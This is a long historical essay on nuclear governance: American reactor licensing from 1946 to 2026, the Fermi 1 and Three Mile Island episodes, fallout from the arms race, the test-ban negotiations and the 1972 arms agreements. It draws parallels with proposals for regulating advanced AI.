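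The shock of Hiroshima led the United States, within ten months, to adopt as official policy a radical plan for international ownership of the world's uranium mines and enrichment plants. No later nuclear agreement has established such ownership. But the opportunity was brief. The consultants started work more than five months after Hiroshima, when the alliance with Moscow was already weakening, and The Spectator (1946) was calling for "a truce to great speeches" and a close study of the facts just as Truman was giving up on the idea. Earlier preparation would have saved some of that time, but the United States would still have been bargaining over an advantage that its leaders expected to keep for many years. The Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis, whom Summerscales interviewed, asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" If so, a good plan and a frightened public may be enough to produce an offer,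 but whether the leading government or company follows through could depend more on how long it expects to stay ahead.

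## Reactor licensing in the United States, 1946 to 2026

Congress passed the first American atomic law in the summer of 1946, while the Baruch Plan was still under negotiation. In 1954 it passed a second law, which set up reactor licensing. Of the nuclear rules, licensing looks most like early rule-making, because it began before any company had a power reactor to license.

### The government monopoly of 1946

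The Army helped draft the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, which would have kept nuclear research largely under military control. Many scientists at Oak Ridge and elsewhere opposed it because they wanted to share findings freely again now that the war was over. Truman withdrew his support, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon offered a substitute that put a civilian commission in charge, according to the Department of Energy. Groves thought McMahon's bill was too weak on security and, according to Atomic Archive, also objected to civilians having custody of the bombs. In a February letter to McMahon, Truman (1946) urged quick action, partly because the new commission would have to carry out any international agreement on inspection.

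Time reported that the House wanted one military officer on the commission but backed down when the Senate refused. The scientists got less of what they wanted on secrecy. According to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, McMahon's original bill focused strongly on research and openness, and the harsh penalties for spreading nuclear secrets were a last-minute change. The final Act classed nearly all information about bombs, fissile material and atomic power as "restricted data", and anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could be executed.

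The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members, and made it the sole owner of all fissile material in the country and of any plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Researchers and doctors could borrow material, but never enough for a weapon, and companies needed a licence to transfer uranium once it had been mined. According to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts*, the Commission could license equipment that used fissile material after Congress had taken ninety days to review the consequences. In practice, the monopoly left no room for a private power industry. Congress admitted in the Act's opening section that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy, and that any law would need revision.

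Such a sweeping monopoly was fairly easy to adopt because hardly any private owners stood to lose from it. The government had paid for the plants and already controlled the material.

### Licences before an industry

By 1954 American officials were afraid of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union in nuclear electricity. Commissioner Thomas Murray had warned that countries short of electricity would move closer to the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, give such worries about prestige more weight than any immediate need for energy. Companies told Congress that they could not make progress without access to secret data.

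The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened up much of that data and let private companies own reactors under licence, although the government still owned the fuel. The Act left the Commission in charge of weapons and required it both to encourage commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from it.

A company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and then an operating licence to run it. In its permit application, the company described the site, the design, the safety features and its operating plans. The Commission's staff reviewed the application, as did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The commissioners could grant a permit before the design was final if they had "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of that general type could run at that site without undue risk to the public. The company could then build the plant, but it could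 not load fuel until it had an operating licence. To grant the licence, the Commission had to find that the plant would adequately protect public health and safety.

The Commission split the licensing decision because it did not know enough to write general standards. Its staff were unsure how long metals would last inside a reactor, or how uranium would react with water at high temperatures. They judged each application separately and let construction proceed while researchers worked on the open questions.

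Congress passed the 1954 Act nine years after the bomb but before Shippingport opened, so rules for commercial reactors were in place before one could have an accident. Congress could act this early because the government monopoly created in 1946 had kept companies out until it was ready to admit them on conditions. Reactor licensing is therefore the fairest test in the American record of what early rules can achieve.

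### The Fermi 1 dispute

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor, later called Fermi 1, on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. It was a fast breeder, which uses fast neutrons to turn uranium-238 into plutonium and makes about 1.2 times as much fissile material as it consumes. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled reactors. The Advisory Committee told the Commission privately that it lacked the information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

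In June Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, told a congressional committee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he would attend the ceremony, although the Commission had not finished its review. The next day Murray revealed the advisers' doubts. The Commission offered their report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress, only if the committee kept it confidential, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. In early August the Commission approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the Commission would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program".

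Three labour unions challenged the permit. In 1960 a federal appeals court agreed with them that the Commission must be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine* (1961). Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure and that the definitive safety finding could wait for the operating licence. He quoted the Commission's assurance that the company had been "on notice since before the first shovel of dirt was moved" that its permit was provisional. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, replied that the Act had only one safety standard and treated a construction permit as a licence, so the standard applied from the start.

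The majority's reading fits a technology that people are still learning about, but by the time regulators make the second decision, the owner has spent most of the money. A refusal would then leave a finished plant idle. Strauss said the Fermi 1 group had spent $8 million before it had a permit.

Fermi 1 received its operating licence, and in October 1966 a fault in its sodium cooling system melted two fuel assemblies. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that no radiation escaped and that the accident did not seriously test the plant's layers of protection. The advisers had been right that the design was poorly understood, but the other safeguards contained the accident.

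### WASH-740 and the liability cap

Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, which was far more than they offered any other American industry but clearly too little for a severe accident. In March 1957 the Commission published WASH-740, a study of what a major accident at a large reactor about 30 miles from a city might do. WASH-740 estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage in the worst case, though it described such an accident as very unlikely.

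Companies told Congress that they would not go ahead without more cover. General Electric threatened to stop work on the Dresden plant in Illinois, and Consolidated Edison said it would not load fuel at Indian Point, near New York City. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover to the private $60 million and capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. The Commission had at first opposed any fixed limit, because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Walker and Wellock write that Senator Clinton Anderson chose $500 million "rather arbitrarily", to avoid giving the industry unlimited cover.

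A cap weakens the incentive liability is supposed to create, since an operator pays nothing for damage above it. But Anderson also used the bill to respond to the Fermi 1 affair. He attached amendments that established the Advisory Committee in law, made its reports on licence applications public, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The industry's need for government help gave Congress this chance to tighten the rules. The Commission disliked all three changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

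### How the Commission lost its credibility

Willard Libby, another commissioner, said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power at birth. Walker and Wellock find that the Commission took safety seriously but saw industrial growth as the more immediate need. That priority caused less trouble while reactors were few and small, but sales rose from four reactors in 1965 to 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600 per cent, while the regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent. The Commission issued construction permits for 38 reactors larger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey before that plant had started up.

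Regulators had relied on the containment building, the strong shell around a reactor, to hold in whatever an accident released. In 1967 a task force concluded that in larger reactors, a melted core could break through this shell if the emergency cooling failed. Safety therefore depended on cooling systems that engineers had barely tested.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the cooling water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of the water ran out through the break that had caused the loss of coolant. The model was a poor imitation of a real reactor, but nobody had predicted the result. The Commission tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the Joint Committee. It had also been diverting money from this kind of research to breeder reactors.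 It issued interim cooling standards in June 1971, then held 135 days of hearings, which led to small but important revisions and much bad publicity.

Early licensing gave the government the power to demand safer designs, but the government did not know what those designs should be. The Commission had a reason to overlook this problem, because it was also responsible for the industry's growth.

After the Fermi 1 dispute, the Joint Committee's staff considered putting promotion and regulation in separate agencies but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory body would have trouble recruiting qualified people. By 1974 critics were comparing the Commission to a fox guarding a henhouse. President Richard Nixon, responding to the Arab oil embargo, wanted a new agency that would license plants faster. Congress split the Commission with support from both sides, although they wanted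 opposite things. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, more than twenty years after the 1954 Act had combined the two jobs.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The control-room instruments confused the operators, who cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half of the core melted. The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. Researchers who followed the local population for two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. But about 144,000 people left the area, and for the first time one poll found that more Americans opposed building new plants than supported it.

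Regulators had assumed that the most likely cause of such an accident was a break in a large pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault that the operators made much worse. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed them on. A presidential inquiry, the Kemeny commission, criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety. It also found that some of the old promotional attitude survived in the NRC's key offices four years after the agencies were separated.

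The NRC then paid much more attention to how people ran the plants. It tightened operator training and testing, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, and set up an office to study operating data from the whole industry. It required each utility to plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles. The NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980. It imposed eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

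### Whether the rules became too heavy

Many supporters of nuclear power argue that regulation became burdensome enough to hold back a useful technology. The Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania is one of their better examples. Its first unit took six years to get from construction permit to operating licence, and its second, permitted in 1974, took 13. In a 1981 survey, plant operators said that constant new orders and reporting duties distracted them from running their plants safely. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin, working for several utilities, found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41 per cent of the plant employees it surveyed reported retribution for refusing NRC requests.

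Longstreth and colleagues, who favour more nuclear power, add that it is far safer and cleaner than coal. If so, the delays probably caused deaths wherever utilities burned coal instead, and a safety review limited to reactors leaves out those deaths.

But regulation was only one cause of the decline. American utilities ordered their last reactors of that era in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, and labour and financing had become more expensive. In the 2000s companies applied to build 28 reactors, but most of those plans collapsed after a recession and a fall in natural gas prices. Stricter oversight was also compatible with better performance. American plants ran just over 60 per cent of the time in the 1980s and had begun to exceed 90 per cent by 2000, although the utilities deserve much of the credit.

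The complaint is strongest where the rules changed during construction. In 1971 a court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to study environmental effects more thoroughly, which delayed pending licence decisions by about two years. New emergency cooling rules led to the closure of one plant and slow redesigns of others.

The NRC later offered a combined construction and operating licence, partly to protect owners from such late demands. The first reactors built under it, at Vogtle in Georgia, needed 180 small design changes, each of which had to go through the amendment process. Any early licensing system for an immature technology is likely either to let owners build before regulators know what they will require, as the old system did, or to fix the details before builders know what will work, as the new one did.

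### The 2025 order and its results

President Donald Trump sided with the critics in Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025, in which he accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". The order called for an 18-month rewrite of the agency's rules, deadlines for licensing decisions, and staff cuts outside reactor licensing. Trump also fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, and a separate order gave the White House the power to review the NRC's draft rules. Nuclear News' *The transformation of the NRC* judges that 2025 changed the agency's membership, its mandate and its relationship with the president more than any comparable period in the previous four decades.

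On 1 July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called it perhaps the most consequential in a generation. The agency also proposed to drop the open-ended duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and replace it with a graded approach, while still assuming that any dose can do harm.

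In October the NRC finalised its first major change to reactor rules under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants may now use test data from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War, but they must still show that the commercial plant meets NRC requirements. On 12 November the agency announced that the Advisory Committee would concentrate on novel and safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee, which Congress strengthened after the Fermi 1 dispute, will therefore be less involved in routine applications, but it would presumably still review a design as unfamiliar as Fermi 1.

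Reviews have become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. Longstreth and colleagues support many of the changes, including the narrower role for the Advisory Committee, but they warn that the NRC must stay visibly independent to avoid losing public trust as its predecessor did. The faster reviews are evidence that the NRC has become more efficient, but it will take years of operation to learn whether the new reactors are as safe as the old ones.

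### What AI researchers take from reactor licensing

Some researchers want a similar system for advanced AI, and Hatz finds this part of the literature "quite optimistic". Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose "affirmative safety", under which developers must show in advance that certain risks stay below set thresholds. Judge and colleagues (2025) favour a single outside regulator with deep technical expertise to oversee AI systems through development, testing and deployment. Trout (2024) draws on nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident, often caps the operator's liability, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

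Proving safety in advance requires tests that the regulator can trust. Reactor regulators understood the physics of fission, but the Advisory Committee's chairman still told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". AI regulators would start with less understanding, because nobody can yet explain in detail why a large model behaves as it does.

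The nearest equivalent of the two-step licence would be one approval before a developer trains a large model and another before the developer releases it. The first approval would have to protect against more risks than a construction permit does, because a finished reactor without fuel cannot melt down, whereas someone could steal or misuse a trained model before its release.

The Atomic Energy Commission was a single regulator with plenty of technical expertise, but its problem was that it also had to promote the industry it regulated. Keeping regulation separate from promotion seems to matter more than having only one agency.

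Liability rules may be the hardest part to copy now. The nuclear industry accepted public hearings in 1957 in exchange for government insurance, because companies would not run their reactors without it. AI companies have already built and sold their systems without government insurance, so a government that offered them a liability cap could probably ask for less in return.

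## The arms race and the first treaties to limit it, 1949 to 1972

Nuclear weapons went without limits for much longer than American power reactors did, and any claim that the delay did little harm has to account for those years. The first treaty to stop the superpowers from spreading fallout with their tests came 14 years after the first Soviet test in August 1949, and the first to cap any part of their arsenals came 23 years after it.

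### How far the arsenals grew

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1963 | 28,100 | 4,200 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 8,300 |
| 1972 | 26,500 | 14,500 |

The American counts are official, and the U.S. government (2014) gives the 1967 figure as the all-time peak. The Soviet numbers are outside estimates and less certain.

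The American stockpile grew almost eightfold between 1955 and 1960. According to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), the United States was six to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union during the build-up and, at the peak, added about 5,000 weapons a year. In the late 1960s the Defense Department, under Robert McNamara, calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy three-quarters of Soviet industry. The arsenal had long exceeded what a threat of such destruction required. Many of the extra warheads were for battlefield use, air defence or attacks on Soviet forces.

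The weapons also became far more powerful. In a thermonuclear, or hydrogen, bomb, a fission bomb sets off a second stage in which light nuclei fuse, and designers can make that stage almost as large as they like. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build one. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They argued that such a pledge could work without inspectors, because developing the weapon would require a test that other countries would probably detect.

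Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead in January 1950. In 1952 Vannevar Bush urged the government to postpone the first test and seek an agreement, but the United States exploded a 10-megaton device that November, about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage bomb three years later. The hydrogen bomb was a second capability threshold, and some well-placed people had proposed a simple rule before anyone crossed it. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, doubted that the rule would have worked. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and carried on.

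### Castle Bravo and the fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Physicists usually blame a lithium isotope that the designers had expected to stay inert, although the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the details of the miscalculation remain classified.

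The explosion threw up a huge cloud of pulverised, radioactive coral. Heavy fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, but the Americans didn't evacuate the islanders until two days later. They eventually moved 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 of their own personnel. The fallout also hit 23 Japanese fishermen on the *Lucky Dragon*, which was 14 miles outside the closed area. The US Navy had closed that area to keep spies out, not for safety. One of the fishermen died in September, possibly in part from the radiation. According to a press article in the National Security Archive's collection, the US National Cancer Institute later attributed up to 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae to fallout.

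The government had meant to keep the test secret, and the world learned of it only when the fishermen came home. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, advised against a moratorium because they believed the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union could use the pause to catch up. President Dwight Eisenhower was more open to one. He complained in May that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", but he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission.

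The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 528 atmospheric tests: 219 by the Soviet Union, 215 by the United States, 50 by France, 23 by China and 21 by Britain. A United Nations list that the National Academies reproduce has 543, including 39 safety tests, with a combined yield of 440 megatons. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union set off 264 of those megatons in 1961 and 1962. Because about 60 per cent of the total yield came in these last two years before the superpowers stopped testing in the air, a treaty in 1960 would have prevented most of it.

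Von Hippel estimates the harm from carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that the explosions created and that will stay in the environment for thousands of years. He starts from a collective dose of 26 million person-sieverts, the sum of the radiation doses to everyone now living or yet to be born. At a risk of 0.05 to 0.2 cancers per sievert, that dose would cause 1.3 to 5.2 million serious illnesses. The estimate uses the standard assumption that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses. About 90 per cent of the dose will come after 2050, and nobody will be able to distinguish these illnesses from the far larger number with other causes.

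A government study in 2001 tentatively estimated more than 11,000 deaths from fallout in the United States. Exposure there began with the first test, Trinity. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2026) used historical weather data to model Trinity's plume and found that fallout reached 46 states within ten days.

The delay did a lot of harm even though no nuclear war happened. That harm is easy to overlook because the people it made ill were scattered and mostly never learned the cause.

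### Two near misses

In the 1940s and early 1950s, American crews kept a bomb's fissile core apart from its explosives until they needed it, so an accident could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the military adopted weapons with the core sealed inside, which were quicker to use, and flew them on bombers that stayed on continual alert. A briefing officer told Eisenhower in 1958 that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

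On 24 January 1961 a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, which pulled out the safety pins and started the arming sequence in both bombs. One bomb opened its parachute and landed almost intact. Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, later reviewed its four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air and the accident had disabled two more, so "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had prevented an explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

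That switch was in the "safe" position and worked, which is the best argument for calling Goldsboro an engineering success. The other bomb weakens that argument because the impact turned its switch to "armed". It had fallen without a parachute, and the impact also broke the contacts it needed to explode. Its main battery had never started either, so the bomb was not close to exploding. But the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) points out that a crash could evidently flip the one device that had saved North Carolina from the first bomb. The same type of switch had failed in other incidents.

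The other near miss came on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American forces were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. That night it surfaced to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, recalled in 1997 that planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead, with searchlights and cannon fire, and blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky. According to other officers, Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. While a signalman and his equipment blocked the ladder, Arkhipov realised that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky before the order reached the torpedo crew.

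The evidence for this story is weaker than popular versions suggest. The National Security Archive (2022), which published Arkhipov's account in English, notes that he mentioned a nuclear weapon only when referring to a newspaper headline, and avoided discussing his own part. The officers who described the order to use the torpedo were not on the conning tower, and the brigade's draft report from December 1962 left the incident out. It seems fairly well established that a frightened captain with a nuclear weapon believed for a few minutes that he was under attack, but it is less clear how close he came to firing.

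Bennett, in a chapter for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, counts thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

### Deterrence, a norm or luck

One explanation for the absence of nuclear war is deterrence, the idea that neither superpower attacked because the other could retaliate. Fear of retaliation was an obvious reason Kennedy and Khrushchev backed away from war over Cuba. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* takes the long run of crises without nuclear use as a sign that people exaggerate the danger. If deterrence is the explanation, waiting for treaties was reasonably safe once each side had weapons that could survive a surprise attack. It was less safe before that, when some American generals wanted to strike first.

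Deterrence does not explain why the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons against opponents that had none, as in Vietnam. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a "nuclear taboo" developed after Hiroshima and made using nuclear weapons increasingly unthinkable. The taboo was weak at first. Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet". In Korea, American planners also had practical reasons for restraint, such as a lack of suitable targets and the need to save bombs for Europe. If Tannenwald is right, an informal norm can protect people before there is a law, but it takes time to develop, and this one grew out of the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

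Neither explanation covers accidents very well. No enemy decision caused the Goldsboro accident, and deterrence can do little to restrain a captain who thinks the war has already started. Weiner (2023) describes a common assumption that deterrence "fails safe", meaning that calm judgment and technical safeguards will prevail when something goes wrong. Weiner contrasts this with the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas's view that the good outcomes were luck. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous.

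B-59 partly fits both accounts. Arkhipov was a trained officer who did what a sensible officer should do, but he was also chief of staff of a four-boat brigade and happened to be travelling on this boat. All three explanations are probably partly right, with deterrence and the norm making a deliberate attack unlikely and luck mattering more in accidents and misunderstandings.

The absence of a nuclear war between 1949 and 1972 does not show how much luck was involved. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for the whole period would have been about 79 per cent, and at 3 per cent a year, about 50 per cent. Officials nevertheless took survival as reassurance that the weapons themselves were safe. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found that they could not calculate how unsafe some bombs were in an accident, but senior officials decided that more studies would be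 enough because no bomb had yet gone off by accident.

### The test-ban talks

Pressure over fallout and a unilateral Soviet halt to testing in March 1958 pushed Eisenhower to negotiate. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then began a testing moratorium and, on 31 October, opened talks on a permanent ban.

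Underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. Tests in the air scatter debris that other countries can collect, but an underground explosion mostly shakes the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every seismograph should record a first movement away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a first movement away from the source and others record one towards it. When the signal is weak or the station is distant, background noise hides that first movement.

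New American data soon suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic. That conclusion was mistaken, but it helped the critics of a ban. They also argued that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity. American negotiators therefore insisted on sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. Eisenhower also hoped inspections would open up Soviet society, while Soviet leaders thought they were a cover for spying. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

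The moratorium collapsed in autumn 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. The United States followed with underground tests about two weeks later.

In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20 inspections a year, reasoning that this would sample 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They came down to eight or ten, and then to seven by early 1963. President John Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev had often said three would be enough. He withdrew that offer in late 1961 and offered two or three again in December 1962.

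A misunderstanding about the number of inspections made things worse. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had discussed it with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away believing that the United States would accept two to four, while Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three, and that Washington had then asked for more.

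The original American reasoning implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. Suppose ten of them were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. Twenty inspections would have about a 90 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, seven would have about 53 per cent, and three about 27 per cent. Real inspectors would have done better by going to the most suspicious places, and improving seismology was leaving fewer doubtful cases. So seven was a meaningful improvement on three, but a cheater could still have escaped detection with seven inspections or been caught with three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control suggests for AI, similarly calls both figures political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

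McNamara thought the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with an imperfect one. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, and conservative senators wanted a system nobody could evade. Washington and Moscow had not agreed on how many inspections to allow or how an inspection would work. Khrushchev ended the dispute when the final talks opened in Moscow in July 1963 by saying he would allow no inspections at all, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

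The negotiators left underground tests out of the ban and agreed on a treaty within ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where countries could detect a violation from outside each other's borders. The Cuban crisis had made both leaders keener on an agreement, and in June Kennedy had promised to stop atmospheric tests as long as other countries did the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Sakharov had pressed the Soviet leadership to accept a ban that excluded underground tests. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

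As a public health measure, the treaty worked well. The three countries that negotiated it had released 409 megatons into the atmosphere by the end of 1962 and released none afterwards. France and China stayed outside the treaty and added 31 megatons before ending their atmospheric tests in 1974 and 1980, respectively.

The test ban did much less to limit the superpowers' weapons than to change where they tested them. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continued, and American officials were preparing larger underground tests before the Senate had voted. Countries have carried out 1,528 underground tests, nearly three times the number in the atmosphere. Kennedy had also hoped a ban would put pressure on China, which tested its first bomb a year later.

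### Bans that came before deployment

Four treaties of this period banned nuclear weapons from places where no country had permanently based them, or from which countries had already removed them. These treaties are exceptions to the pattern of late rules, although all four came after the Trinity test.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | What it bans | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | 1959 | Military bases and all nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Soldiers and equipment that support research |
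| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit, on the Moon or stationed elsewhere in space | Missiles that pass through space on their way to a target |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | 1967 | Nuclear weapons in Latin America | Visits by nuclear-armed ships, which each country decides on |
| Seabed Treaty | 1971 | Nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor more than 12 miles from a coast | Submarines |

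The Antarctic Treaty allows its members' observers to go anywhere on the continent at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this while refusing to let more than three inspection teams a year into its own territory. Openness in Antarctica carried little risk because inspectors there could not learn anything that would help an enemy choose targets.

Most of these bans also left the more useful weapon unrestricted. A bomb in orbit would have been more expensive, more exposed and harder to aim than a missile in a silo. A bomb fixed to the seabed would have been inferior to one on a submarine, which can move and hide. When the Soviet Union later tested a system that sent a warhead into orbit but brought it down before it completed a full circuit, American officials said this did not break the Outer Space Treaty.

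Latin America is a harder test, because some countries there were interested in nuclear technology that could lead to a bomb. Several governments proposed the ban around the time of the Cuban crisis, after seeing how a superpower's missiles could make the region a target. Brazil and Argentina took part in the negotiations, but neither was fully bound until 1994. In the meantime both ran secret enrichment programmes, which they opened to each other and to international inspectors only after civilian governments had replaced military ones. The treaty may have helped by giving them a respectable agreement to join, but it did not stop the programmes.

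The clearest sign that timing was not enough is the MIRV, a missile with several warheads that can each hit a different target. Both superpowers wanted it. The United States first tested one in 1968 and had not deployed any when strategic arms talks with the Soviet Union began in November 1969. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend deployment. The American negotiators proposed to ban testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. This would have prevented the Soviet Union from catching up, because it had not yet tested a MIRV. The Soviet side proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing. This would have let it catch up, and the United States could not have verified the ban. The first American MIRVs went into service in June 1970.

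The advance bans probably succeeded mainly because hardly anyone wanted what they prohibited. Being early still helped, because no military service had a budget or career structure built around seabed missiles, and no government had to dismantle anything. Such a ban may also become more valuable later, if a weapon that looked useless becomes attractive. The Outer Space Treaty faces that test now. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit, which Russia denies.

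### The agreements of 1972

By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States, and each country could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The two countries had no such equality in 1946, when Baruch and Gromyko could not find a sequence of steps that left neither side exposed.

It also changed how American officials thought about missile defence. If one country could shoot down most of the missiles that survived its first strike, it might be tempted to strike first, and the other country would build more missiles to get through. McNamara put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967. Kosygin was indignant at the idea that defending one's people could be wrong. Over the next few years Soviet leaders came to accept the argument, partly because they did not want to compete with American defensive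 technology.

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, far too few to stop a full attack. The other agreement, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, with about 1,600 on land compared with 1,054 for the United States, but did not limit bombers or missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), in which the United States was ahead.

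The negotiators avoided the inspection problem that had ruined the comprehensive test ban by limiting things that satellites could count. Satellites could see missile silos, which take many months to dig, and the large radars that a missile defence needs. Both countries promised not to hide their launchers or interfere with each other's satellites. The agreement did not cover the number of warheads inside each missile, because satellites could not see them.

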